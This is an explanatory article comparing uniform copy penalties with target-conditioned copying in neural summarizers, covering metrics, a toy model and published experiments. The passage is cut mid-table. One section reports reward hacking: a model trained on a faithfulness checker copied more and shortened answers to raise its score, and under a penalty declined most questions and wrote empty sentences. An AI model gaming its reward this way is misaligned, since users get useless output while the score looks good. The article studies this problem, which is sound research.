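# Conditioning Summarizers on a Target Level of Copying Instead of Penalising Copying

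## How copying is measured, and what a uniform penalty does

Automatic summarization uses a computer to shorten a text while keeping its main points. An extractive summary copies words, phrases or whole sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. Most real summaries do some of both. *Extractiveness* is how much of a summary's wording is copied verbatim from the source, and abstractiveness is the opposite.

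Summarizers built on language models often copy more than their developers want. The simplest remedy is a *uniform copy penalty*, which lowers every summary's score for overlapping the source, with the same weight for every request. The alternative is *conditioning on a target*, in which the model receives a desired level of copying as an input and its developers train or steer it to match that level. The choice between them depends on how much the right amount of copying varies between requests and whether anyone can specify that amount.

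*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) sorts summary sentences by how much of a source sentence they preserve. The most extractive are identical to a source sentence. Next come continuous pieces of a source sentence, then source sentences with some words deleted, then sentences that fuse pieces of several source sentences in their original order. On CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news articles with bullet-point highlights, exact copies and continuous pieces made up about 3.5% of the sentences in human summaries, but about 70% of those from the pointer-generator network, a 2017 summarizer with a built-in mechanism for copying source words. That network learned by imitating human summaries, without any reward, so copying can arise before any reward training. The training data also matter. When trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose one-sentence summaries reuse little wording,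 the same network produced no exact copies or continuous pieces.

Reward training also encourages copying, because a copied sentence is almost always accurate and takes no skill to write, while every paraphrase risks an error that lowers the reward. Unless the scoring also penalises copying, training will favour it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, saw this at OpenAI when they trained summarizers on 60,000 human comparisons and got what they called "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences and skipped irrelevant openings. The labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers looked for copying as a quick check on accuracy. The labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written reference summaries, but not to the article's first three sentences.

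### Copy rate, coverage and density

Song, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling the Amount of Verbatim Copying in Abstractive Summarization*, define the *copy rate* as the percentage of a summary's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also appear in the source:

Copy rate = (summary n-grams that occur in the source) / (all n-grams in the summary)

With n = 1 this counts shared vocabulary. With larger n it counts shared phrasing.

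*Coverage* and *density* come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, which presents 1.3 million news articles with the summaries that 38 publishers wrote for search engines and social media. Both measures start from a list of copied fragments. A program reads the summary from left to right, and at each word it looks for the longest run, starting there, that also occurs somewhere in the article. If there is one, the program marks the run as a fragment and jumps to the word after it. If there is none, it marks the word as new and moves on by one. Write |S| for the number of words in the summary and |f| for the number of words in a fragment f. Then, with both sums running over all the fragments:

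Coverage = (1/|S|) × Σ |f|

Density = (1/|S|) × Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the average length of the copied fragment each summary word belongs to, counting zero for words outside any fragment. In Grusky and colleagues' example, a 10-word summary contains one fragment of three words and one of four, so its coverage is 7/10 = 0.7 and its density is (3² + 4²)/10 = 2.5.

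Density squares the length of each copied run, so two summaries with the same coverage can have different densities. A 20-word summary with a single copied run of ten words has a coverage of 10/20 = 0.5 and a density of 10²/20 = 5. If another 20-word summary copies ten words one at a time, with new words in between, its coverage is still 0.5 but its density is only 10/20 = 0.5. A reader who knows the article would recognise the ten-word run at once but might not notice the scattered words. The copy rate also separates the two cases once n is larger than 1. At n = 2, the unbroken run accounts for 9 of the summary's 19 two-word sequences, while the scattered words account for none.

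Each measure has quirks that matter when it is used as a reward or a target. Coverage counts a single shared word as a fragment, so it equals the copy rate for n = 1, and words like "the" and "of" raise it even in summaries that nobody would call copied. Density has no fixed maximum. A 20-word summary copied whole has density 20 and a 60-word one has density 60, so the same density target means different things at different lengths. A summarizer can also game a density target by copying one long run of text and writing the rest freely.

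All three measures only match strings. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) show a 15-word output about a supreme court. It repeats its source except for two substitutions, "decision" for "verdict" and "that" for "which". By the formulas above, its coverage is 0.87, but its density is only about 3.9, compared with 15 for an exact copy. Any reader would call the sentence copied, so Dreyer and colleagues built an abstractiveness score that also counts matches with gaps.

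### Two fixed pressures from 2018

Two papers from 2018 describe the first attempts to apply a fixed pressure against copying to neural summarizers. One applied it during training and the other during decoding, when the finished model picks its words.

Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, added a novelty reward to reinforcement learning. They took the share of a summary's distinct three-word sequences that do not occur in the source, and multiplied it by the length of the summary relative to the human reference, so that a model could not collect the reward with a very short text:

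Novelty = (distinct trigrams not in the source / distinct trigrams in the summary) × (summary length / reference length)

The total reward was 0.9 times ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with the human reference, plus 0.1 times novelty. Apart from a length factor, novelty is the share of new trigrams, which equals one minus the copy rate for n = 3 if each distinct trigram counts once. Ignoring the length factor, rewarding novelty with a weight of 0.1 therefore amounts to penalising copying with a weight of 0.1 for every article.

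In that paper's ablation, 26.06% of the trigrams in the model's summaries were new before reinforcement learning. Training on ROUGE alone lowered this to 19.78%. With the novelty reward it rose to 37.31%, still far below the roughly 72% in human summaries, while ROUGE-1, the single-word version of the score, fell only from 41.06 to 40.72. Five human judges gave the finished system 6.35 out of 10 for readability, against 6.76 and 6.79 for two earlier summarizers by other researchers. They did not compare it with the same model trained without the novelty reward, so the lower readability may have another cause.

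As a control in the same paper, Kryściński and colleagues occasionally inserted a random word that was not in the article into an ordinary model's summaries. The share of new trigrams rose from 25.35% to 26.45%. A random word counts as much towards novelty as a good paraphrase does, and only the ROUGE part of the reward discourages such noise.

Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, left training alone and changed how a finished pointer-generator network searches for its output. At every step this network computes a coefficient m between 0 and 1. Near 1 it generates the next word from its vocabulary, near 0 it copies one from the source. The average of m had settled around 0.53 in training but fell to about 0.17 when the network wrote summaries by itself. Weber and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score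 of each partial summary:

Penalty = η × max(0, m* − average m so far)

The penalty is linear in the shortfall below m*, which is set to 0.4, and η grows with the length of the partial summary. Summaries that copy too little are not penalised.

The penalty mainly reduced long copied runs. In the variant of the network that also had a term against repetition, the share of 25-word sequences copied verbatim from the article fell from 28.72% to 3.93%. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.82 to 36.22, which Weber and colleagues attribute partly to shorter outputs (about 50 tokens instead of 60). On 500 validation articles, the average m rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, well short of 0.4, because the penalty competes with the model's own probabilities. The coefficient m is only a proxy for copying, because a network can generate a word from its vocabulary that is also in the source.

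One of the printed penalised summaries contradicts its article. It says that photographs of detainee abuse "may have been made public right away", but the article reported that they would not come out immediately. A single sample proves little, but Dreyer and colleagues later found that *faithfulness* (whether the source supports everything a summary says) fell as the pressure against copying increased.

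The decoding penalty has a target, m*, but its value was the same for all articles. Song and colleagues describe both methods as ways to suppress copying, and observe that summarizers at the time produced one summary per text, with a copy rate fixed for the whole collection.

### Copying that readers want

A fixed pressure would do no harm if all copying were laziness. Much of it is not:

- Direct quotations. A speaker's words have to stand as spoken, and a paraphrase inside quotation marks is a misquotation.
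- Names, dates, sums of money and rare technical terms, which have no synonyms. Kryściński and colleagues made room for these themselves: in the supervised part of training they taught the network to copy named entities, numbers and out-of-vocabulary words whenever the human summary contained them. The novelty reward had no such exemption. Since it counted trigrams, it spared a lone surname in a new sentence and fell on any name or phrase of three words or more.
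- Legal and contractual wording, where a synonym can change an obligation. *LexSumm and LexT5* (2024), a benchmark for summarizing legal texts in English, reports that more than 80% of the words in the summaries come from the source in every one of its datasets. Shared two-word sequences are less common, so the figure is evidence of a shared vocabulary more than of long quoted passages.
- Claims that are easy to distort. Song and colleagues call more copying the single most effective way to avoid changing the meaning of the original, and the human judges whom Durmus and colleagues recruited found more unfaithful sentences as overlap with the source fell.
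- House style. In the data that Grusky and colleagues collected, BuzzFeed's summaries seldom contain long copied fragments, while one from Fox Sports consists largely of phrases from the article. Professional editors wrote both.

A uniform penalty on overlap lowers a summary's score as much for twenty words of a quoted apology as for twenty words of pasted background. Developers could try to write rules that exempt legitimate copying, and a program can easily find names, numbers and text in quotation marks. But no rule about the text alone can determine whether a summary should include a clause of a lease word for word, because that depends on who will read the summary.

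### A toy model of the two approaches

A toy model, invented for this text, shows exactly how a penalty differs from a target. Its numbers do not describe any real system.

Let e be the extractiveness of a summary on a scale from 0 to 1, and e* the best value for a given request. Quality falls with the squared distance from e*. The reward also has a bias b toward copying, and the developer subtracts a uniform copy penalty with weight L. Training then maximises

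−(e − e*)² + be − Le

Setting the derivative −2(e − e*) + b − L to zero gives

e = e* + (b − L)/2

The penalty lowers every summary's level of copying by L/2, regardless of how much the summary should copy. Suppose the reward has no bias (b = 0) and the developer applies L = 0.4 as a precaution. A contract summary that should be at 0.9 ends up at 0.7, and a news digest that should be at 0.5 ends up at 0.3.

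A uniform penalty can work even when requests need different amounts of copying, provided the bias is the same for each. If b is 0.4 for every request, then L = 0.4 cancels it, and both summaries copy as much as they should, although e* differs between them. The penalty goes wrong when the bias varies between requests or the developer misjudges it.

Is the bias the same everywhere? Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured something close to b. They studied long answers that a model writes from retrieved passages, not summaries, but the reward was of a familiar kind: the share of an answer's sentences that an automatic checker finds supported by the passages. Let ρ be the share of copied sentences, and let s_c and s_a be the rates at which the checker supports copied sentences and the model's own. Splitting the average in two gives

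Reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The reward is linear in the amount of copying, and its slope, the support gap s_c − s_a, corresponds to b. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker marked about 96% of copied sentences as supported, compared with 85% of the sentences the model wrote itself, a gap of 11 points. The gap was about 4 points on RAGTruth, 2.5 on ClapNQ and 21 on ELI5, three other question-answering collections. Because the bias varies this much, a single penalty weight that suits ASQA would be several times too strong for ClapNQ and about half as strong as ELI5 requires.

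Pham and colleagues also tested a copy penalty as a remedy. Without it, reinforcement learning on this reward raised the copy share on ASQA (the share of words inside verbatim runs of at least five words) from 38.8% to 72.8% and shortened the answers from 74 words to 14. This is *reward hacking*, raising a measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure. They then added the penalty and set its weight to the average support gap on the training questions, 0.071 for this model, which is the toy model's L = b. The copy share fell to 11.8%, far below the original 38.8%. The model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, and 67.4% of the supported sentences it wrote in its own words were empty, meaning that the question alone was enough to support them.

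The toy model cannot produce this outcome, because only e can vary in it. A real model can also refuse, and a refusal copies nothing. How much the penalty increases refusals seems to depend on the model. Under the same recipe, Llama-3.1-8B's copy share fell from 38.0% to 15.5% on average over five collections, while its refusals rose only from 4.7% to 7.0%. Each of these penalty results comes from one training run.

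Pham and colleagues instead propose giving a copied sentence no credit, however well the passages support it. This kept refusals low on all four models they tested. They acknowledge that the method still treats all copying alike, and write that the plain faithfulness reward already produces verbatim quotation for applications that prefer it. A developer who followed that advice would set the amount of copying for each application by changing the reward, whereas conditioning on a target lets a single model vary the amount with each request.

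In the toy model, this means replacing the penalty −Le with a term −k(e − c)², where c is the requested extractiveness and k the weight on matching it. The best response becomes

e = (e* + kc + b/2)/(1 + k)

If the requested level c equals the best level e*, the summary's copying level differs from e* by b/(2(1 + k)). With b = 0.4 and k = 4, the error is 0.04, compared with 0.2 without the correction. A large enough k shrinks the effect of any bias, so the developer does not need to know b, and b may vary between requests. Unlike a penalty, the term also increases copying when a summary copies too little.

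If the request is wrong, the error becomes

e − e* = (k(c − e*) + b/2)/(1 + k)

Suppose someone asks for a contract summary at 0.5, the proper value for a news digest. With the same b and k, the result is 0.62, which is 0.28 too low and a larger error than the 0.2 caused by the needless penalty. The opposite mistake, asking for a news digest at 0.9, gives 0.86.

| Setting | Contract summary (best value 0.9) | News digest (best value 0.5) |
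|---|---|---|
| Bias 0.4, no correction | 1.0 (the formula gives 1.1, above the limit) | 0.7 |
| No bias, penalty 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Bias 0.4, penalty 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bias 0.4, correct target, k = 4 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Bias 0.4, the other request's target, k = 4 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

A larger k makes the summary follow c more closely, which reduces the error from a bias in the reward but increases the error from a mistaken request. When the reward has no bias, a target with k = 4 beats the needless penalty of 0.4 as long as c is within 0.25 of the best value. When the bias is exactly 0.4 on every request, the penalty makes no error, so no target can improve on it.

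A developer can use both a penalty and a target. With a penalty L and a correct target, the error is (b − L)/(2(1 + k)), so the penalty can remove the part of the bias that all requests share, and the target can shrink what remains. However, the penalty does not correct a mistaken c. A user who wants "a short version of this lease" has probably never thought of extractiveness as a number, so somebody or some other system has to supply one.

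## Pushing a decoder away from copying: Amazon's measurements

Dreyer and colleagues at Amazon measured how much faithfulness a summarizer loses when it is pushed to copy less. They built a copying penalty that they could adjust on a trained model, and paid people to check 10,200 of the resulting summaries. They published the work in 2021 and revised it in 2023.

### A penalty on the square of the run

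Like Weber and colleagues' penalty, the constraint works during decoding, but it grows with the square of each copied run instead of linearly. A copied fragment f of |f| words multiplies the probability of the whole summary by

λ(f) = 2^(−|f|²/h²)

The parameter h is the length at which a single fragment halves the summary's probability, so a smaller h means a harsher penalty. The decoder then searches for the summary with the highest value of

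(the model's probability for the summary) × (the product of λ(f) over all copied fragments)

At h = 4, a copied run of ten words multiplies the probability by 2^(−100/16), or about 0.013. Two runs of five words multiply it by about 0.11, and ten words copied one at a time multiply it by about 0.65. Dreyer and colleagues squared the run length so that the penalty would be greatest for long, recognisable runs.

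The total number of halvings is Σ|f|²/h². Grusky and colleagues define density as Σ|f|² divided by the length of the summary. So if the same program finds the fragments, the constraint is a uniform copy penalty on density times summary length, with weight 1/h².

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the decoder has to apply the penalty in instalments. It uses beam search, which keeps a handful of promising partial summaries and extends each by one token at every step. For each candidate token, the program checks whether it would extend a copied run, and to what length l. If it would, the program multiplies the token's probability by λ(l) and divides out the λ(l − 1) that it applied at the previous step. The net factor is

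λ(l)/λ(l − 1) = 2^(−(2l − 1)/h²)

At h = 4, the penalty factor is 0.96 for the first word of a copied run, 0.68 for the fifth and 0.44 for the tenth. The factors for all ten words multiply to the same 0.013 as before. At h = 2, the factors for the first, fifth and tenth words are 0.84, 0.21 and 0.04. A new word ends the run, and the next copied word gets the first-word factor again.

A lone surname therefore carries almost no penalty. At h = 4, a 20-word quotation has a penalty factor of about 0.00000003, and changing one word in the middle raises the factor to about 0.0004. This gives the misquotation an advantage of more than ten thousand to one, which only the model's own probabilities can outweigh.

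Using 1/λ in place of λ turns the penalty into a reward for copying. A smaller h then makes the summaries more extractive.

### Measuring the result with MINT

The abstractiveness score that Dreyer and colleagues built to count matches with gaps is called MINT (metric for lexical independence of generated text). Unlike density it has a fixed range, from 0 to 1, which makes it easier to set against a percentage of faithful sentences:

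MINT = 1 − harmonic mean of (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, lcsr)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the copy rates for sequences of one to four words, smoothed so that a zero does not break the formula. The last component, lcsr, is the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the summary. A common subsequence is a series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A summary that copies whole sentences in their original order scores 0.

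The harmonic mean stays close to its smallest component, which is usually p₄, so MINT responds much more to broken phrases than to new vocabulary. For example, the near-copied sentence about the supreme court has copy rates of 87%, 71%, 54% and 33%, and an lcsr of 87% (the paper prints 80%, but 13 of the 15 words match). Without smoothing, its MINT score is about 0.42, so even a near-copy can score above 0.4. Leaving out the subsequence term would give 0.46, so allowing for gaps changes the score only a little.

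### Seventeen settings, 600 summaries each

The summarizer was BART, a model with about 406 million parameters that Facebook researchers released in 2019. For CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, Dreyer and colleagues used published versions that other researchers had trained on those collections. They trained two more on Multi-News, in which professional editors wrote one summary for each cluster of news articles. One received at most 800 words of each cluster and the other at most 500.

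Each model summarized test articles from its own collection under four settings: no constraint, a copying penalty at h = 4, a copying penalty at h = 2, and a copying reward at h = 2. The XSum model also ran with a stronger reward, at h = 1.

A program picked one sentence at random from each summary, favouring longer sentences, and three crowd workers judged whether it was faithful by comparing it with the nine source sentences closest to it in meaning. A faithfulness of 90% therefore means that a sentence picked this way has a 90% chance of being faithful. The chance that a whole summary is faithful is lower, at about 73% for three sentences if errors occur independently.

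Only about 15% of the workers who took the entry test passed. When workers judged one set of 600 summaries again several weeks later, the rate was 92.0%, compared with 91.2% the first time. The crowd's rates for seven other sets had a correlation of 0.88 with those of professional news editors, who had earlier judged the same sets by comparing complete summaries with complete articles.

Each cell below gives abstractiveness (MINT) and then faithfulness, both in percent.

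| Setting | CNN/Daily Mail | Multi-News, 800 words | Multi-News, 500 words | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, h = 1 | not run | not run | not run | 55.8 / 53.7 |
| Reward, h = 2 | 9.7 / 94.8 | 26.8 / 82.2 | 33.6 / 73.5 | 74.5 / 51.7 |
| No constraint | 17.6 / 91.2 | 37.0 / 73.5 | 45.9 / 66.5 | 80.8 / 45.3 |
| Penalty, h = 4 | 43.5 / 87.0 | 56.1 / 68.5 | 62.3 / 59.7 | 84.0 / 43.7 |
| Penalty, h = 2 | 70.8 / 76.7 | 76.2 / 53.5 | 79.7 / 46.5 | 88.3 / 40.7 |

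Faithfulness fell from each row of the table to the next in every column, though some of the drops are within sampling error, especially for XSum. On CNN/Daily Mail, the share of unfaithful sentences rose from 8.8% without a constraint to 13.0% at h = 4 and 23.3% at h = 2.

The harsher penalty also reduced faithfulness more for each point of abstractiveness gained. On CNN/Daily Mail, going from no constraint to h = 4 lowered faithfulness by 1.6 points for every 10 points of abstractiveness gained, and going from h = 4 to h = 2 lowered it by 3.8. The other three models show the same pattern.

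One example in the paper shows such an error. A newspaper reported that a panda cub at the National Zoo made its debut on a Wednesday, in a five-minute live stream. The summaries with MINT scores of 46% and 67% get this right. The one at 79.5% uses new wording but wrongly says that the cub was born that Wednesday, in a live-streamed birth that lasted five minutes.

### One setting gives four levels of copying

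The penalty at h = 2 produced an abstractiveness of 70.8% on one model and 88.3% on another. At h = 4 the spread was wider, from 43.5% to 84.0%. The parameter sets how strongly copying is penalised, but how much copying remains also depends on how much the model would copy without the penalty. Without a constraint, the CNN/Daily Mail model had a density of 15.4, so the penalty had long copied runs to break up, and h = 4 raised its abstractiveness by 26 points. The XSum model started at a density of 2.4, and the same setting moved it by 3 points. Real penalties, unlike the one in the toy model, do not shift every summary by the same amount.

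Suppose a publisher wants an abstractiveness of about 56% from every model it runs. The 800-word Multi-News model reaches that level with a penalty on copying at h = 4, but the XSum model reaches it only with a reward for copying at h = 1.

A developer could turn the penalty into a rough target by searching for the value of h that gives the desired average amount of copying on a particular model and collection. But the developer would have to repeat the search for each new model or kind of text, and it would control only the average. The published figures are averages over 600 summaries, so they do not show how much individual summaries varied.

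### What the training data contribute

Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's points and used it to estimate faithfulness at 50% abstractiveness. The estimates were 84.4% for CNN/Daily Mail, 68.9% and 64.4% for the two Multi-News models, and 56.7% for XSum. The XSum figure is an extrapolation, because that model's lowest measured abstractiveness was 55.8%, but a large gap also appears within the measured range. At about 56% abstractiveness, the CNN/Daily Mail model's interpolated faithfulness is 82%, while the XSum model's measured faithfulness is 53.7%. That gap of about 29 points is twice the 14.5-point drop in faithfulness under the harshest penalty on CNN/Daily Mail.

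The probable reason is that some reference summaries contain facts that the model's input lacks. XSum uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary and gives the model only the rest. A model trained to imitate such summaries learns to add facts that are missing from its input. The two Multi-News models differ only in how much of the articles they received. The 500-word version learned from summaries that more often referred to text it never saw, and it was less faithful at a given level of abstractiveness. The stronger reward for copying lowered the XSum model's abstractiveness from 74.5% to 55.8% but raised its faithfulness by only two points.

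In this experiment each model summarized articles from its own collection, so the training data and the test articles changed together. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, held the articles fixed. They ran a BART model trained on CNN/Daily Mail on 50 XSum articles, and about 97% of the words in its summaries came from the source, the same share as on CNN/Daily Mail articles. The human summaries of those XSum articles took only 61% of their words from the source. So at least the level of copying depends on the model rather than on the article it is summarizing.

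The error rate at a given level of copying also depends on the system. In a second comparison on CNN/Daily Mail, Dreyer and colleagues collected judgements on older summarizers. One of them, which picks out source words before it writes, had an abstractiveness of 17.2%, close to BART's 16.8% on the full test set, but its faithfulness was 67.3% against BART's 91.2%. Durmus and colleagues had found something similar among sentences that were neither exact copies nor continuous pieces of a source sentence. Those from the pointer-generator network had 13% new trigrams and a faithfulness score of 70%, while those from a later system built on the pretrained language model BERT had 39% new trigrams and scored 95%. A better model can therefore be both more abstractive and more faithful.

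### The case for a mild penalty

The best case for a uniform penalty is the CNN/Daily Mail model at h = 4. Its density fell from 15.4 to 4.6, and the share of four-word sequences taken from the source fell from 72% to 35%. ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 41.0 to 41.5. Faithfulness fell by 4.2 points, but with 600 sentences per setting, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 points.

Raters also tended to prefer the penalised summaries when Dreyer and colleagues showed them pairs, one with the penalty at h = 4 and one without. For CNN/Daily Mail, 46.5% found the penalised summary more informative and 36.5% preferred the other. The lead on coherence was smaller, at 39.2% to 36.7%. The penalty is a good trade-off for a developer whose summarizer copies long passages of news that readers have no use for.

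The penalty looks less good on the other models. Raters found the penalised Multi-News summaries more coherent (39.8% to 35.8%) but less informative (34.7% to 39.8%). For XSum, about 65% saw no difference, and the rest slightly favoured the summaries without the penalty. The raters' definition of informativeness covered relevance, importance and similarity to the human summary, but not accuracy, so a summary containing a false statement could still be rated more informative.

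The penalty did little harm partly because it changed so little. On the full CNN/Daily Mail test set, it reduced the longest common subsequence with the source from 89% of the summary to 78%. More than three quarters of the words in the penalised summaries therefore still appeared in the source in the same order, though not always consecutively. Much of the gain in abstractiveness must have come from small edits that broke up long copied runs, which carry less risk than a thorough rewrite.

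How much further a developer should go depends on what abstractiveness is worth. Dreyer and colleagues combine the two measures as

(2 × faithfulness + abstractiveness)/3

On CNN/Daily Mail, this score is highest under the harshest penalty, at 74.7, compared with 72.5 at h = 4 and 66.7 without a constraint, although nearly one sentence in four is unfaithful under that penalty. If faithfulness counts three times as much as abstractiveness instead of twice, h = 4 scores higher, by 76.1 to 75.2. The score also rewards abstractiveness in every summary, so an accurate quotation lowers it even when the reader asked for one.

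A developer who tuned h on ROUGE alone would have missed the drop in faithfulness. On the 800-word Multi-News model, going from no constraint to h = 4 lowered faithfulness from 73.5% to 68.5% but left ROUGE at 45.8.

### Does the trade-off hold for current language models?

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a current large language model. Doing so would require applying a decoding penalty at several strengths and having people judge the faithfulness of the summaries. Work from 2024 to 2026 addresses several closely related questions, but none of it measures what happens when a penalty forces such a model to copy less.

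The models still copy more than expert writers do, at least in science. *Not too long do read*, a 2025 comparison of one- or two-sentence summaries of scientific papers, found that human researchers used a larger share of new word sequences than any language model tested. Llama 4 and gpt-oss were the most abstractive models. Developers could therefore still have a reason to penalise copying.

In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that the trade-off has weakened. They collected human judgements on 2,025 summaries from nine models and correlated faithfulness with abstractiveness. The correlation was −0.24 for BART and Flan-T5, two older and smaller models, and −0.14 for four open language models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral. For GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1 it was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero.

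Those three models were free to copy, however, and presumably paraphrased where it was easy. A penalty also affects the sentences they would otherwise have copied. Their summaries were 96% to 97% faithful on average, and with so little variation a correlation would be hard to detect. BART on CNN/Daily Mail was also highly faithful before the penalty, and it still lost 14.5 points at h = 2. I think these figures most likely mean that the flat part of the curve has grown longer, but they cannot show where it ends.

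Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead pushed models towards copying in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, a study of answers to questions about supplied passages. Across six models, those that copied more had fewer hallucinations. The researchers then prompted DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, to answer by selecting and reordering sentences from the passages. Its average faithfulness score was 91.0, compared with 71.9 under a baseline prompt. But automatic checkers produced these scores, so part of the gain may only reflect the kind of support gap that Pham and colleagues measured.

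BLooP (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) is the decoding method most similar to the one in the Amazon experiment. At each step it adds a constant reward to the score of every token that would complete a two-token sequence from the source. For Llama 3.1 8B the constant is 3, which multiplies the token's odds against an unrewarded token by e³, or about 20. The reward stays the same as the copied run gets longer, whereas the factor 1/λ grows.

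Human judges compared 50 pairs of summaries by Llama 3.1 8B and found the one with BLooP more faithful in nine pairs (18%) and less faithful in four (8%), with the rest tied (74%). Iyer and Caragea call the improvement significant, but a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to four about 27% of the time. The sample is too small to establish an effect, although the direction agrees with the reward rows for BART. The models are also small and date from 2024, and because BLooP only rewards copying, these results don't cover the side of the curve where a penalty would do harm.

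## Setting the copy rate through the choice of training words

Song and colleagues changed what the model learns by choosing which words of the human summaries count in training, whereas a decoding penalty works against what a finished model has learned. Their task was headline writing, where the source is the first sentence of a news article and the summary is its title. They used about 4 million such pairs from Gigaword, a collection of news articles from 1995 to 2010, and 199,000 from Newsroom.

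### Which words count

Before training, a program sorts the words of each human headline into *seen* words, which also occur in the source sentence, and *unseen* words, which do not. In one of the paper's examples, the source reports that a toddler missing in Pennsylvania has been found dead, and all five words of the headline, "Missing Pennsylvania toddler found dead", are seen. In another, the source describes a premier's anger about the "snail-paced progress" of rebuilding after an earthquake, and the headline, "premier enraged by slow progress of post-quake reconstruction", includes the unseen words "slow" and "post-quake". Both collections have about two seen words for every unseen one.

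The program then hides a chosen share of the seen words and a chosen share of the unseen words behind a placeholder. The model predicts each hidden word from the source and the headline up to that point. After "Missing Pennsylvania", for instance, the right answer is "toddler". Training reduces the loss

Loss = −Σ log P(hidden word | source, headline so far)

where the sum runs over the hidden words only. To write a new headline, the model fills in a placeholder at the end of the text, adds another one and continues.

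Suppose the program hides only seen words. The model can still choose any word in its vocabulary, and no rule forbids "slow". Yet about 99% of the words it writes come from the source. The reason is that the probabilities of all words must add up to one, so raising the right answer lowers the rest. The model computes a score for every word w, and each training step pushes that score in proportion to

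(1 if w is the hidden word, otherwise 0) − P(w)

A word absent from the source is never the hidden word, so training always lowers its score. After millions of examples, the model has learned that the hidden word appears in the source.

The same reasoning covers the mixtures in between. Let P(w) be the probability that a model trained on all headline words would give to w, and let r(w) be the share of words of its kind, seen or unseen, that the program hides. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are

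Q(w) = r(w)P(w) / Σ r(v)P(v)

with the sum over all words v in the vocabulary. This is a general result about weighted training data, and a real model only approximates it. If the program hides every unseen word but only half of the seen ones, the odds of any new word against any source word double. Where ordinary training would give new words a third of the probability, this model gives them half.

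In the ideal case, then, choosing the training words applies the same factor for or against copying in every document. This is gentler on necessary copying than Dreyer and colleagues' penalty. If an ordinary model gives 99% to a surname from the source, doubling the odds against it lowers that to 98%. Changing one word in the middle of a 20-word quotation gains a factor of about two, compared with more than ten thousand under their penalty at h = 4. But because the factor does not grow with the length of the copied run, this method cannot enforce the copyright limit of eleven consecutive words that Song and colleagues mention.

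### What the mix changed

Song and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each mix. The table shows copy rates, in percent, for single words and four-word sequences. It also shows ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap of two-word sequences with the human headline.

| Words used in training | Gigaword: 1 word | 4 words | ROUGE-2 | Newsroom: 1 word | 4 words | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
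| Seen only | 98.9 | 20.3 | 14.5 | 99.2 | 31.2 | 21.5 |
| Seen, some unseen | 86.7 | 16.1 | 19.4 | 92.3 | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Near the natural mix | 81.0 | 13.2 | 20.0 | 87.8 | 21.2 | 23.9 |
| Larger share of unseen | 74.0 | 10.6 | 19.2 | 82.2 | 17.4 | 23.0 |

In a second set of four models, the program also hid a tenth of the words in the source sentence. This hardly affected the single-word copy rates, but it raised ROUGE-2 a little in every case, to 20.4 for the natural mix on Gigaword.

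The mix moves the copy rate in the expected direction but does not fix its value. Human headlines take about two thirds of their words from the source, while the model trained near that proportion takes 81%. Even the model with the largest share of unseen words copies more than humans do. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) offers a likely explanation. It found that summarizers learn to copy first. On CNN/Daily Mail, the models' overlap with the source levelled off well above that of the human summaries. The models became better at predicting the more abstractive human summaries, but they still gave higher probability to the extractive ones, and decoding favours the most probable text. A developer who wants a particular copy rate therefore has to train a model, measure its output and adjust the mix.

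ROUGE-2 is highest at or near the natural mix in both collections. This is almost guaranteed, because the human headlines used for comparison have the natural mix. A model would therefore lose ROUGE points for copying more, even when a reader had asked it to.

The "pure extract" from the model trained on seen words consists mostly of single words and short phrases picked out of the source sentence and joined together. Nearly all its words come from the source, but only a fifth of its four-word sequences do. In BART's CNN/Daily Mail summaries, 35% of four-word sequences came from the source even under the milder Amazon penalty. The tasks differ, though, because a headline of about eight words has to shorten a sentence of about thirty, which leaves little room for long copied runs.

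### A reranking term that favours copying

Song and colleagues also added a way to influence copying after training. Beam search ends with several finished headlines, and a reranking step picks one. One of their three scoring rules is

Score = (log-probability of the headline)/(number of words) + min(1 − 1/r, 0)

Here r is the headline's single-word copy rate, scaled by a tuned constant. Ignoring the constant, a headline copied in full loses nothing, one with 80% of its words from the source loses 0.25, and one with 50% loses 1. To outscore a fully copied headline, the 80% headline needs an average probability per word about 28% higher.

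With this rule, ROUGE-1 on Gigaword rose from 38.87 to 39.19, while ROUGE-2 stayed at about 20.4. The copy rates in the table come from decoding without reranking. The rule only favours copying, and it can choose only among headlines the model has already generated, so it adds little control beyond what the training mix provides.

### Moving to another collection

A model that copies should depend less on the style of its training headlines, because it takes its words from the input article. Song and colleagues tested this by training models on Gigaword and running them on Newsroom.

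| Model | ROUGE-1, trained on Newsroom | ROUGE-1, trained on Gigaword | ROUGE-2, trained on Newsroom | ROUGE-2, trained on Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure extract | 43.2 | 39.4 | 21.8 | 17.3 |
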